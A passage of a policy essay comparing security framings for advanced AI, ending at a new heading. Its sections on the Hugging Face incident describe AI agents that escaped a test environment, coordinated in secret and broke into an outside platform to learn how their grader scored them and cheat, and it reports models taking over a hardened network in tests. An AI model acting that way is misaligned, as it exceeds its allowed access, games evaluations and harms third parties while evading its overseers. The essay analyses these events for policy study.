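The Ogata-Sen commission paired protection with empowerment. UNDP added solidarity, meaning attention to people's dependence on one another across borders, and put agency at the centre. It defines agency as people's ability to act on their own values and commitments, including when they take part in collective decisions. UNDP concedes that security policies can disempower the people they protect, for example by treating certain groups as weak.

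Refugees face this problem when they must let a camp's cameras scan their faces to get emergency help. As Corrigan says, refusing is not a realistic option for them. Estonia has done better with its digital government, which offers people convenience and leaves them some power to check on the state. According to UNDP, Estonians have a constitutional right to see the personal data that the state holds on them, and the system logs every use of that data. The logs helped officials investigate abuses quickly.

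This concern with agency may be the most valuable thing that human security adds to the debate about advanced AI. If one government or company built a superintelligence, kept it under control and used it to give everyone food, medicine and safety from crime, a measure of people's welfare would show a great success. But people might lose the power to replace their rulers, strike or refuse to cooperate, because nobody would need their work. UNDP rejects the idea that achievements in wellbeing are enough by themselves, so it would have grounds to count this as a loss of security even before anyone was physically harmed. Human rights advocates writing for Just Security already list the concentration of power in a few corporations among the harms of AI.

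### What they would do first, and with whom

An official who accepted these arguments would look first for severe harms and for the people least able to avoid them, whether the cause was a hostile state, a company, a criminal, an accident or the official's own government. Sensible early measures would include paying for cyber defences in countries that are slow to detect attacks, testing systems where people will use them, restricting state surveillance and ensuring that injured people can get a remedy. Staying ahead of a rival would matter only as a way to protect people, for instance from conquest.

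The official would also work with people whom a national security council rarely invites:

- Affected people, who notice things that experts miss. UNDP's authors describe research with 1,500 people in 18 villages in eastern Afghanistan. The villagers treated roadblocks as a sign of insecurity and women's presence in the market as a sign that conflict had eased. Traditional counts of deaths in battle would have missed both.
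- Civil society. The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than 50 organisations from four continents to work on AI policy and campaigns.
- Small and middle powers, which have little hope of winning a race and may gain a lot from common rules. The same coalition wants to coordinate countries other than the United States and China.
- UN bodies, which can bring together governments that don't trust each other and pay for projects in countries that the leading AI companies neglect.

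A budgetary argument also supports this approach. In Rethinking Security's *Protecting Human Security in a ‘War-Ready’ UK* (2026), Joanna Frew reports on three discussions with British civil society groups about their government's security strategy. She says the government cut overseas development spending to increase the defence ministry's budget. The discussions were not about AI, and the groups work for peace and human security, so their criticism does not show what the British public thinks. But a finance minister who had to choose between a national AI project and hospitals' cyber defences would face a similar trade-off.

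### Where catastrophe fits

The definition of human security does not exclude human extinction or nuclear war. The human rights scholar Rhoda Howard-Hassmann (2012), in *Human Security: Undermining Human Rights?*, thinks one merit of the narrow view is that it covers collective, existential threats such as climate change, which do not directly violate anyone's rights. Loss of control over an AI system would fit her description well.

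Most supporters of human security have given AI catastrophe little attention. Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, took part in a symposium for UNDP's 2022 report, but the report's chapter on technology does not discuss loss of control or extinction. Corrigan's brief does not discuss them either. Domino and Weedon mention both dangers but describe them as "imagined future catastrophes" that dominate discussion and draw attention away from what AI is doing to people now. Mahbub ul Haq's team showed the same preference for everyday harms in 1994, when they played down nuclear war.

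There are some signs of change. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in July 2026 amid warnings of "catastrophic harm" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. So have Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against catastrophic risks.

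Domino and Weedon's discussion of the Hugging Face incident shows both a strength and a weakness of their approach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on evaluations. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". Domino and Weedon focus instead on the people who designed the test, and on OpenAI's admission that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May.

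Describing AI models as rogue can let the company responsible for them off lightly. But a company can be careless and its systems can also be hard to control, and carelessness is worse when they are. Courts and regulators will need engineers to tell them what such systems might do, so technical research on models and efforts to hold companies accountable should support each other.

A legal remedy also comes after the harm, and nobody can claim one after extinction. Human security has an advantage here over an approach that relies mainly on remedies, because its focus is what Howard-Hassmann describes as "early warning and prevention", which this kind of danger requires. A consistent supporter of human security would therefore put loss of control near the top of the list of threats. It would be reasonable to disagree about how likely it is, but not to leave it out because it has not happened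 yet.

### Does it weaken human rights law?

Howard-Hassmann's main argument is a warning to people who use "human security" broadly. A state that has ratified a human rights treaty is not allowed to choose which rights to respect or whose. Its citizens can demand that it enforce their rights, and can sometimes complain to an international body. Human security gives individuals no such standing. Governments decide which parts of it to pursue, and she fears that some would use it to distract attention from their abuses. For example, a government that used facial recognition to find protesters could advertise its generous programme to protect teenagers from cybercrime.

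She is right about many harms. Treaties already prohibit torture, discrimination and the persecution of minorities, so calling them threats to human security gives victims nothing new. An author in Global Voices' *The digital crown* (2026) insists that people must have a legal way to seek redress when AI violates their rights, and human security cannot provide one.

Howard-Hassmann also says that the idea of human security is worth having when it identifies new threats, new victims, new duties or new ways to respond. Advanced AI is a good example. People can rarely ask a foreign state to protect their human rights. If an American lab lost control of a system that then shut down power stations in Kenya, Kenyans might struggle to show that the United States had violated their rights, especially if nobody had intended the damage. Human security would at least give the American government a reason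 to consider them before it let the lab proceed. It is sensible to use human rights law wherever it applies and human security for dangers that the law does not cover.

### Could strong states use it to justify intervention?

The suspicion has a historical basis. Howard-Hassmann recounts that one of Canada's human security initiatives was to commission the report that set out the responsibility to protect, including its case for military intervention. With advanced AI, a powerful government might bomb another country's data centre and say it acted for humanity. Hendrycks and his co-authors also contemplate strikes on data centres, but in their plan the attacker openly defends its own interests. A humanitarian justification might win more sympathy and be harder to argue against.

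Supporters can reply that resolution 66/290 rules out force, which formally answers the objection. They can also fairly say that strong states have never needed the term "human security" to attack weaker ones. The best safeguard would be to agree in advance who may authorise action against a dangerous AI project, and to give the countries most likely to be targeted a say in the decision.

Governments can also apply human security at home. The Australian article *Rethinking human security in a new era of threats* (The Strategist, 2025) recommends spending on housing, education and mental health because a united and healthy population makes the nation stronger. This may be good advice, and it could persuade a defence minister who would ignore an appeal to compassion. But the argument gives no reason to help people whose suffering does not weaken the state, such as refugees in another country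 or the low-paid workers abroad who label data for AI companies.

### Who would enforce it?

This is the hardest objection to answer. Sinozic-Martinez and Jahnel (2024), in *TA for human security*, apply Mary Kaldor's ideas to AI and describe three "security cultures", or established ways of dealing with threats from technology:

- Dual use, which grew out of efforts to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
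- Cybersecurity, in which the US government and technology companies work closely together.
- Technology assessment, in which researchers, officials and citizens study how an invention affects people's rights.

They favour technology assessment because it puts people first, but acknowledge that it lacks the governance frameworks and private backing of the other two. Howard-Hassmann also finds existing institutions limited. UN human rights committees can monitor, shame and persuade governments but cannot compel them. She found no sign that the Human Security Network, made up mostly of minor powers, had significantly changed how the world protects people.

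A partial reply is that human security does not need its own enforcement agency, because governments could use their existing export controls, courts and power to license dangerous products to protect people in general. A law that required labs to prove they could control a system before training a stronger one would serve human security even if a national security agency enforced it. Shaming states also changes their behavior more than cynics expect. Howard-Hassmann cites statistical research in which ratifying a human rights treaty improved a state's conduct on average.

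But this reply depends on persuading the governments that have the power, and nobody can force the United States or China to listen. Sinozic-Martinez and Jahnel find some hope in the treaties on nuclear and chemical technologies, in which networks outside government played a crucial role, though they say those agreements took 50 to 70 years to create. Anyone who shares Paul Christiano's fear of an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year would therefore have to start with the states that can already stop a lab.

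## Two alternatives: securing humanity as a whole, or avoiding security language

The states that could stop an AI lab have rarely acted together against a danger to everyone. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why and proposed a third framing, which aims to protect humanity as a whole. Other scholars distrust security language altogether and would prefer that governments regulate AI much as they regulate medicines and aircraft.

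### Existential security

Sears (2020) begins *Existential security* with the fact that people can now destroy their own civilisation, and perhaps their species. He thought national security and human security were both seriously limited as ways of dealing with this danger, and that national security could increase it. For example, a government that feels threatened may build more warheads, which puts everyone in more danger.

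Sears's alternative takes humankind as its referent object. The main dangers are human-made threats that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. This list is much shorter than UNDP's, and it includes a hostile army only if that army could cause a catastrophe on this scale. National security relies on military force and the balance of power, while Sears wanted states to rely more on mutual restraint and on resilience, the ability to withstand a disaster and recover. His key actors are states and global political institutions, which would plan for future generations as well as people alive today. They do not include the civil society groups and affected people whom supporters of human security want to involve.

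A president who adopted Sears's framing would care about a Chinese lead only to the extent that it made a catastrophe more likely. That would often favour a six-month pause for safety, but if the president had good evidence that Chinese developers were more reckless, the same concern for humanity could justify refusing the pause. The framing also leaves out the many harms that do not endanger humanity as a whole, such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors.

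### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Sears completed a doctoral dissertation shortly before he died in March 2023. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, he asked why states so often fail to act against threats to humankind. There is no world government to act on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide whether macrosecuritisation succeeds. He examined ten attempts, three of them closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

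- The great powers at least partly accepted the case for extraordinary action on the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause.
- They did not accept it for international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss or AI.

Sears counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue called it a threat to humanity's existence and proposed an extraordinary solution, but states then did too little to remove the danger or sufficiently reduce it.

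He found that macrosecuritisation failed when leaders feared a rival power ("the Other") more than the common danger. Three conditions affected which fear was stronger: how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government, and what leaders believed about the threat.

### The atomic bomb and the ozone hole

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch proposed an international authority that would control the dangerous stages of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and punish violators without any country being able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

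The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, which would have meant disarming before anyone could check whether the Soviets were secretly building one. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Sears's theory fits these events well. Many scientists and some politicians had described the bomb as a danger to everyone, but each government treated the other as the greater threat. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 paper on the history of the bomb, describes President Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control. Stalin seems never to have considered it. Even if a shared fear of extinction had fully persuaded both leaders, they would still have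 had to decide who disarmed first and arrange inspections they both trusted.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer was thinning severely over Antarctica each spring. The cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and later agreed to phase them out. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the protocol during the Cold War.

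Sears counted this among the successes, and scientists did persuade governments to treat the ozone hole as everyone's problem. But CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Fairly few companies made them, and the largest could sell substitutes. Even an American president who cared only about Americans would have had good reason to sign, to prevent skin cancer. The case shows that rivals can cooperate against a global danger when doing so requires little sacrifice, but it is weaker evidence about whether appeals to humanity can persuade them to give up something important.

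Advanced AI looks more like the bomb in this respect, because governments expect it to bring military power. But in 1946 the United States already had the weapon it was offering to give up, whereas nobody yet has a superintelligence. This difference is encouraging, because governments might find it easier to agree not to build something than to agree on who destroys theirs first.

### Does the record count against Aschenbrenner?

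Critics have used Sears's theory against Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States must win the AI race. In *Situational Awareness* he mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and three of his seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China. The critics fear that such language will help create the race it describes. Officials who believe national survival depends on AI may race against a rival who is not really competing, as Americans did during the Cold War when they feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to use part of its lead for safety, but officials who had spent years pursuing supremacy might find it hard to slow down.

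Other readers objected that part of this argument is true by definition. Sears defined macrosecuritisation failure to include an inadequate response to the danger, so such failure is dangerous by definition. The argument therefore needs evidence that national framings cause such failure. One of the critics accepted that the wording was poor and the definition "quite slippery", but thought Sears's case studies supported the causal claim.

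The objection is fair, and it points to a way to test the theory. A historian would first have to establish from officials' memos and speeches which framing they had accepted, and only then look at the outcome, using a measure such as warheads or tonnes of CFCs. It would be circular to treat the collapse of talks as evidence that the national framing had won.

With only ten cases, one or two doubtful ones also matter. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to Sears, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviets cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which are not among the ten cases, are an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

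A further difficulty is that national self-interest may have helped to bring about one of Sears's successes, the convention on biological weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that states first dismantled their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and negotiated the convention afterwards. The United States gave up its programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. Lewis-Jones, who supports existential security and wants to abolish nuclear weapons, likewise concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security.

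Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think that the choice of referent object matters less than what threat officials see and how they respond to it. A government that feared AI-assisted biological weapons might require labs to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make every other country safer too. Even a rule designed only to stop China from copying American model weights could also keep the weights from terrorists. But a government that mainly feared defeat by China would have reason to speed up AI development, which would put other countries in more danger. Their account explains the biological weapons case better than a simple contrast between the nation and humanity does, and it fits the bomb equally well.

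Governments may also neglect these dangers for reasons unrelated to rivalry. The 2026 research on the bomb cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They thought of it as distant and beyond their control. Politicians who will leave office in a few years have a similar reason to put off dealing with it. Declaring AI a threat to humanity would not by itself overcome this neglect.

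### Who speaks for humanity?

Some critics of existential security worry about what would happen if it succeeded. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same name, observe that anyone who invokes an emergency on humanity's behalf must first decide who counts as humanity and what it needs. People have often decided this badly, as when colonisers classed some peoples as "savages", closer to nature than to civilisation, and committed violence in civilisation's name. Talk of a single threatened humanity can also hide that some people create the danger while others are most exposed to it.

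Hobson and Corry fear that existential security could become the work of "a global security elite" and serve powerful interests "posing as humanity". Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation unless governments greatly strengthened their powers of prevention. They warn that this idea leads to global surveillance. With AI, the United States and China might agree that powerful models were too dangerous for anyone else to train, and then keep training their own.

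Sears acknowledged the problem in a September 2020 message that Belfield quotes. He asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work obscured differences between people. He thought calling existential risk a global priority required a truly global discussion.

A good reply to Hobson and Corry is that nobody needs a theory of humanity to know that extinction would include them. People disagree about the remedy, because somebody has to give up computing power, admit inspectors or forgo a useful product. The safeguards that supporters of human security want, such as limits on monitoring and a say for countries outside the AI race, would also reduce the danger of domination in efforts to secure humanity as a whole, provided they bound the strongest states too.

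The reply does not remove the worry entirely. When one government abuses its emergency powers, some of its citizens can flee abroad or ask other governments for help. They would have nowhere to go if every major power took part in the same emergency.

### Taking AI out of security politics

Ole Wæver, a founder of securitisation theory, introduced the idea of desecuritisation, which means moving an issue from emergency politics back to ordinary debate. Hobson and Corry recall that Wæver was criticising people who wanted to extend "security" to the environment, poverty and gender equality without considering what its "us-and-them" logic would do to those issues. In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, Wæver describes security as a quality "not of threats but of their handling". By this reasoning, someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still not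 want security officials to take charge of it.

Climate change gives supporters of security language a reason for caution. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse* blames that language for turning climate policy into a matter for states pursuing their national interests, and recommends returning the issue to public debate. Abiri sees the same effect with AI, where security language turns a choice with several reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question about national survival. Companies have also learned to use this language. In 2025 Amazon told the US government that policies promoting "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.

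Olaf Corry, the co-author of the response to Sears, had earlier described a position between emergency and ordinary politics. He distinguished a threat, which causes harm directly, from a risk, meaning conditions that make harm possible later. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a version of this distinction, shown here with examples from AI:

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials see | An enemy or danger that could destroy what they value | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem they can manage like others |
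| What they aim for | Defence | Better management and more resilience | The best balance of benefits and costs |
| What they can justify | Secrecy and other exceptional measures | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
| AI example | Sabotaging a rival's data centre | Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release | Weighing a chatbot's usefulness against its errors |

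They applied it to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press, labelling passages by theme. In a 2019 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. About 11% of the labels in that report concerned militarisation and 3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2% concerned militarisation and 20% regulation. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to show that the US government did not talk about AI in a single way. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, also attributes differences in policy to local institutions. Chinese officials, for example, tend to treat AI's dangers as problems of social stability and national development.

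Most of the technical and scientific statements referred to humanity as a whole. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this comparison as threat language. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientific meetings, also warned of existential risks but proposed research and careful international governance rather than emergency powers.

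Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk to the language of threat, and hope governments will eventually move AI into ordinary policymaking. But they admit that risk language can make people feel permanently insecure. Hobson and Corry add that risk language can spread security measures further than threat language does. An enemy can be defeated, but almost any computer might help cause some future harm, so officials could always find a reason to monitor more computers.

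Many useful rules need no security language. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers already accept similar duties. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells doubt that governments could go much further without such language. They think a system to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first.

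### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for ordinary politics in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI will most likely, though not certainly, develop as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence could make things much worse.

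The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took up Kapoor and Narayanan's question of whether AI is normal. He accepted much of their economic argument but thought AI's risks were abnormal, because AI can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens those not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

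They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under an arms export law. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but underestimated how much everyone else would need it.

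Kapoor and Narayanan would put resilience first. When worms began to spread across the internet, engineers improved browsers and operating systems, installed security updates faster and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Software that finds flaws far faster than a person can has been freely available for years and became a core tool for defenders. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that withholding powerful models would gain only a few months, because others soon catch up, and that a cheaper training method could end even that delay.

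This argument is persuasive about misuse, especially biological attacks, because an attacker has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, and defenders can intervene at each step. It is less persuasive about loss of control. Unlike a flaw-finding program, OpenAI's models chose a target when they broke into Hugging Face. Better-defended computers would make such attacks harder, but the developers would still have a system that did things they had not intended. If a future system were better at finding weaknesses than every human defender, resilience alone would be a poor plan.

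People who reject the comparison with normal technology can still disagree about what governments should do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concludes that the United States and the West must keep control of AI's direction. Sears also thought AI was abnormal, but wanted the great powers to restrain themselves together.

### Is ordinary politics fast enough?

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at normal policymaking. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals and schools to act on warnings, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. By the spring of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that people on both sides agreed on, such as independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

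How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. In 2025 Kapoor and several co-authors published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* jointly with forecasters who expected much faster progress. The two groups agreed that AI would behave mostly like a normal tool until someone built strong artificial general intelligence. They expected models to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. By December 2026 models had already largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. This progress does not disprove the forecast about routine tasks, but it gives lawmakers less reason to assume they have until 2029.

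The bomb shows what can happen when agreement comes late. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, they depend on it and find it hard to give up. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends asking, for any AI proposal, whether evidence of the risk is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in. Evidence of misuse often will, because small attacks usually give warning of larger ones, but evidence of loss of control may not. If Paul Christiano's fears for the coming year are justified, a law that takes three years to pass will probably come too late.

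Emergency politics can be fast and still go wrong. The US government's directive on Fable 5 took effect quickly, but outsiders could not judge whether it was necessary.

Governments can also act quickly under ordinary law. Aviation regulators can ground a model of aircraft within days of a crash because legislators gave them that power in advance. A legislature could likewise decide which test results would allow a regulator to halt an AI training run, how long the halt could last and which court would review it. This would keep most AI policy open to ordinary debate while allowing a quick response to the few dangers that can't wait. Congress would still have to pass such a law, and the law would not stop a lab in another country.

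## How each framing ranks the same AI hazards

A legislature giving a regulator emergency powers over AI would have to decide which dangers the regulator should deal with first. Officials often rank dangers by estimating the harm each might do, but the estimate depends on what they count as harm. A method common in national security and another from human security research can rank the same dangers very differently.

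### Two ways to measure danger

National security agencies often use a simple formula, which the Federation of American Scientists applied to AI in May 2026:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the damage that follows. Officials can lower the risk by reducing any of the three. Vaccination, for example, greatly reduced the danger from polio without eliminating the virus.

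Human security had no agreed measure when the political scientist Gary King and the health researcher Christopher Murray proposed one in *Rethinking Human Security* (2001). They defined it as the number of years a person can expect to live outside "generalized poverty". A person is in generalized poverty if they fall below a minimum level in any important area of life. The suggested minimums included an income of $365 a year in 1985 prices, five or six years of schooling, and the right to vote in at least one free and fair election. Leaving aside an optional discount for distant years, the formula is:

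Years of human security = ∫ [1 − P(t)] × S(t) dt

S(t) is the chance that the person is alive at time t, and P(t) is the chance that, if alive, they are in generalized poverty. If someone has a 90% chance of being alive in a given year, and an 80% chance of being above every minimum if alive, that year adds 0.72 of a year to their total. A minister choosing between malaria nets and police training could fund whichever added more years.

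A serious flaw in the measure is that a year lived below any of the minimums counts for nothing, just like a year after death. If an AI accident killed someone who was certain to stay poor for life, the total would not fall. King and Murray also left out future generations, so human extinction would count only as the loss of the remaining years of people alive today. Anyone who shared Nathan Sears's concern for humanity's future would think this greatly understates the loss.

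### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a country of ten million people faces three dangers this year. A hostile state may attack the country's hospital computers, an AI system that controls hospital equipment may malfunction, and a rival may steal the country's most advanced AI model. The figures below are fictional.

| | Attack on hospitals | Malfunction in hospitals | Theft of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
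| Chance that it begins | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that defences fail | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Immediate deaths if they fail | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Expected deaths if only hostile acts count as threats | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected years lost, at 40 years per death | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Expected years lost if a theft makes war 1 percentage point likelier | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 |

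The malfunction is twice as dangerous as the attack. But an official who scores threats by hostile intent has to give the malfunction a zero, and because the formula multiplies its factors, the total risk is also zero. The formula doesn't require hostile intent, so the official can avoid this by counting anything that could start the harm as a threat, including a disease such as polio.

Intent still deserves some extra weight because attackers adapt, which is one reason the Federation of American Scientists warns that the formula is only a rule of thumb. Suppose defences would fail 10% of the time at half of the hospitals and 90% of the time at the other half. A malfunction would strike at random, so the average failure rate would still be 50%. An attacker who could tell the hospitals apart would choose the weaker half, which would raise the expected deaths from an attack from 100 to 180.

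A count of immediate harm to people gives the theft a loss of zero, because nobody dies or becomes poor when a spy copies a file, but this leaves out the risk that the theft leads to war. The last row of the table assumes that a successful theft would make war one percentage point more likely, and that the war would cost each resident two years on average. The expected loss is then 25% × 1% × 20 million years, or 50,000 years. If the theft made war only 0.1 percentage points more likely, the loss would be 5,000 years and the malfunction would rank first again.

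King and Murray would want the war included, because their measure is about the future and they hoped for better forecasts of conflict. But an analyst without a forecast may leave the war out, and so in effect predict that it won't happen.

A national security official might instead measure the theft in months of military lead lost. If a successful theft erased a twelve-month lead, the expected loss would be three months, and both hospital disasters would count as zero. There is no standard way to convert months of lead into years of life.

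### Five AI hazards

This table gives a rough priority for five hazards under the two main framings and the two alternatives. People who share a framing would still disagree about some of the entries.

| Hazard | National security | Human security | Existential security | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state steals a model | Very high: keep spies out of the labs | Low, unless it makes war or repression likelier | High if it speeds up a dangerous race | Medium: set security standards for labs |
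| Models that can break into hardened networks | High: control access and arm the defenders | High: protect hospitals and other essential services | Medium: prepare for systems that attack on their own | High: repair software faster |
| AI agents break into Hugging Face | Medium: find out whether a rival could exploit the failure | Medium: hold the developer to account | Very high: find out why control failed | High: investigate it as an industrial accident |
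| Chatbots harm minors | Very low | High: protect children and compensate families | Very low | High: lawsuits and product rules |
| A government uses AI against its own people | High in a rival state, low at home | Very high: limit surveillance | Low, unless it endangers civilisation | High where courts are independent |

### Theft of a model by a rival state

Aschenbrenner would rank the theft of a powerful model first and would expect it to end the United States' lead. A supporter of existential security would worry more about losing time for safety checks. Aschenbrenner pays less attention to what the theft would mean for people outside the United States and the country that stole the model, who would be exposed to it whichever government controlled it.

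A thief who had a model's weights could probably run the model without its developer's safeguards. A supporter of human security might still make the mistake of overlooking the theft until someone used the model. The first victims might be dissidents whom the thief's government already watched, or patients at a badly protected hospital in a third country. Human security gives officials good reason to help those people prepare, but few ways to prevent the theft.

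### Models that can break into hardened networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It gave the network strong security controls and did not plant a way in for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network only in April.

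GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models did their own security research and built some of their own tools. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

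The test had important limits. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and unlike those of most organisations. But the models might have done better with a bigger budget or human guidance. Even with these limits, the models' progress from a weak network to a hardened one in eight months is alarming.

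An official focused on national security would probably expect hostile states to attack government and military networks with AI models that can find software flaws, and would want to control access to those models. The same official might also see the models as a useful weapon and be reluctant to report every flaw they found. Someone concerned with human security would expect hospitals and small firms to suffer first, because they have few cybersecurity specialists.

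Recent attacks fit the second prediction better. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models that anyone can download, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC's chief executive also blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

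This evidence also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience, because controls on the newest models would not stop criminals who use older ones. But the evidence covers only attacks that organisations noticed and reported. A foreign intelligence service with a better model would try to stay hidden, so its victims might never appear in the NCSC's figures.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems, some of which were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR sent two of its staff and a colleague from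 Redwood Research to work inside OpenAI for six days.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program scored the test, so that they could trick it. Early news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents carried out the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

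Neither measure captures this attack well. OpenAI called the agents' behaviour unintended, so an official looking for a hostile state or criminal would find none and might score the threat at zero. Yet the agents searched for weak points as a human attacker would, which makes them more dangerous than equipment that fails at random. Two months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had written that weak oversight could turn a powerful AI system itself into a threat. King and Murray's total would hardly change either, because the attack damaged a company's security rather than anyone's health or income.

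A supporter of existential security would rank the incident near the top because of what a more capable system might do next time. People who prefer ordinary politics would correctly expect similar accidents at other companies. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Better-protected passwords would have stopped some of these accidents but would not have made the agents easier to control.

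Aviation is a useful model for the response because investigators can examine a crash without the airline's invitation. METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and its staff worried that their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. Domino and Weedon add that the investigation did not cover governance, although it described several human decisions that contributed to the attack. A public investigator could look at those decisions as well as the agents' behaviour.

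### Chatbot harm to minors

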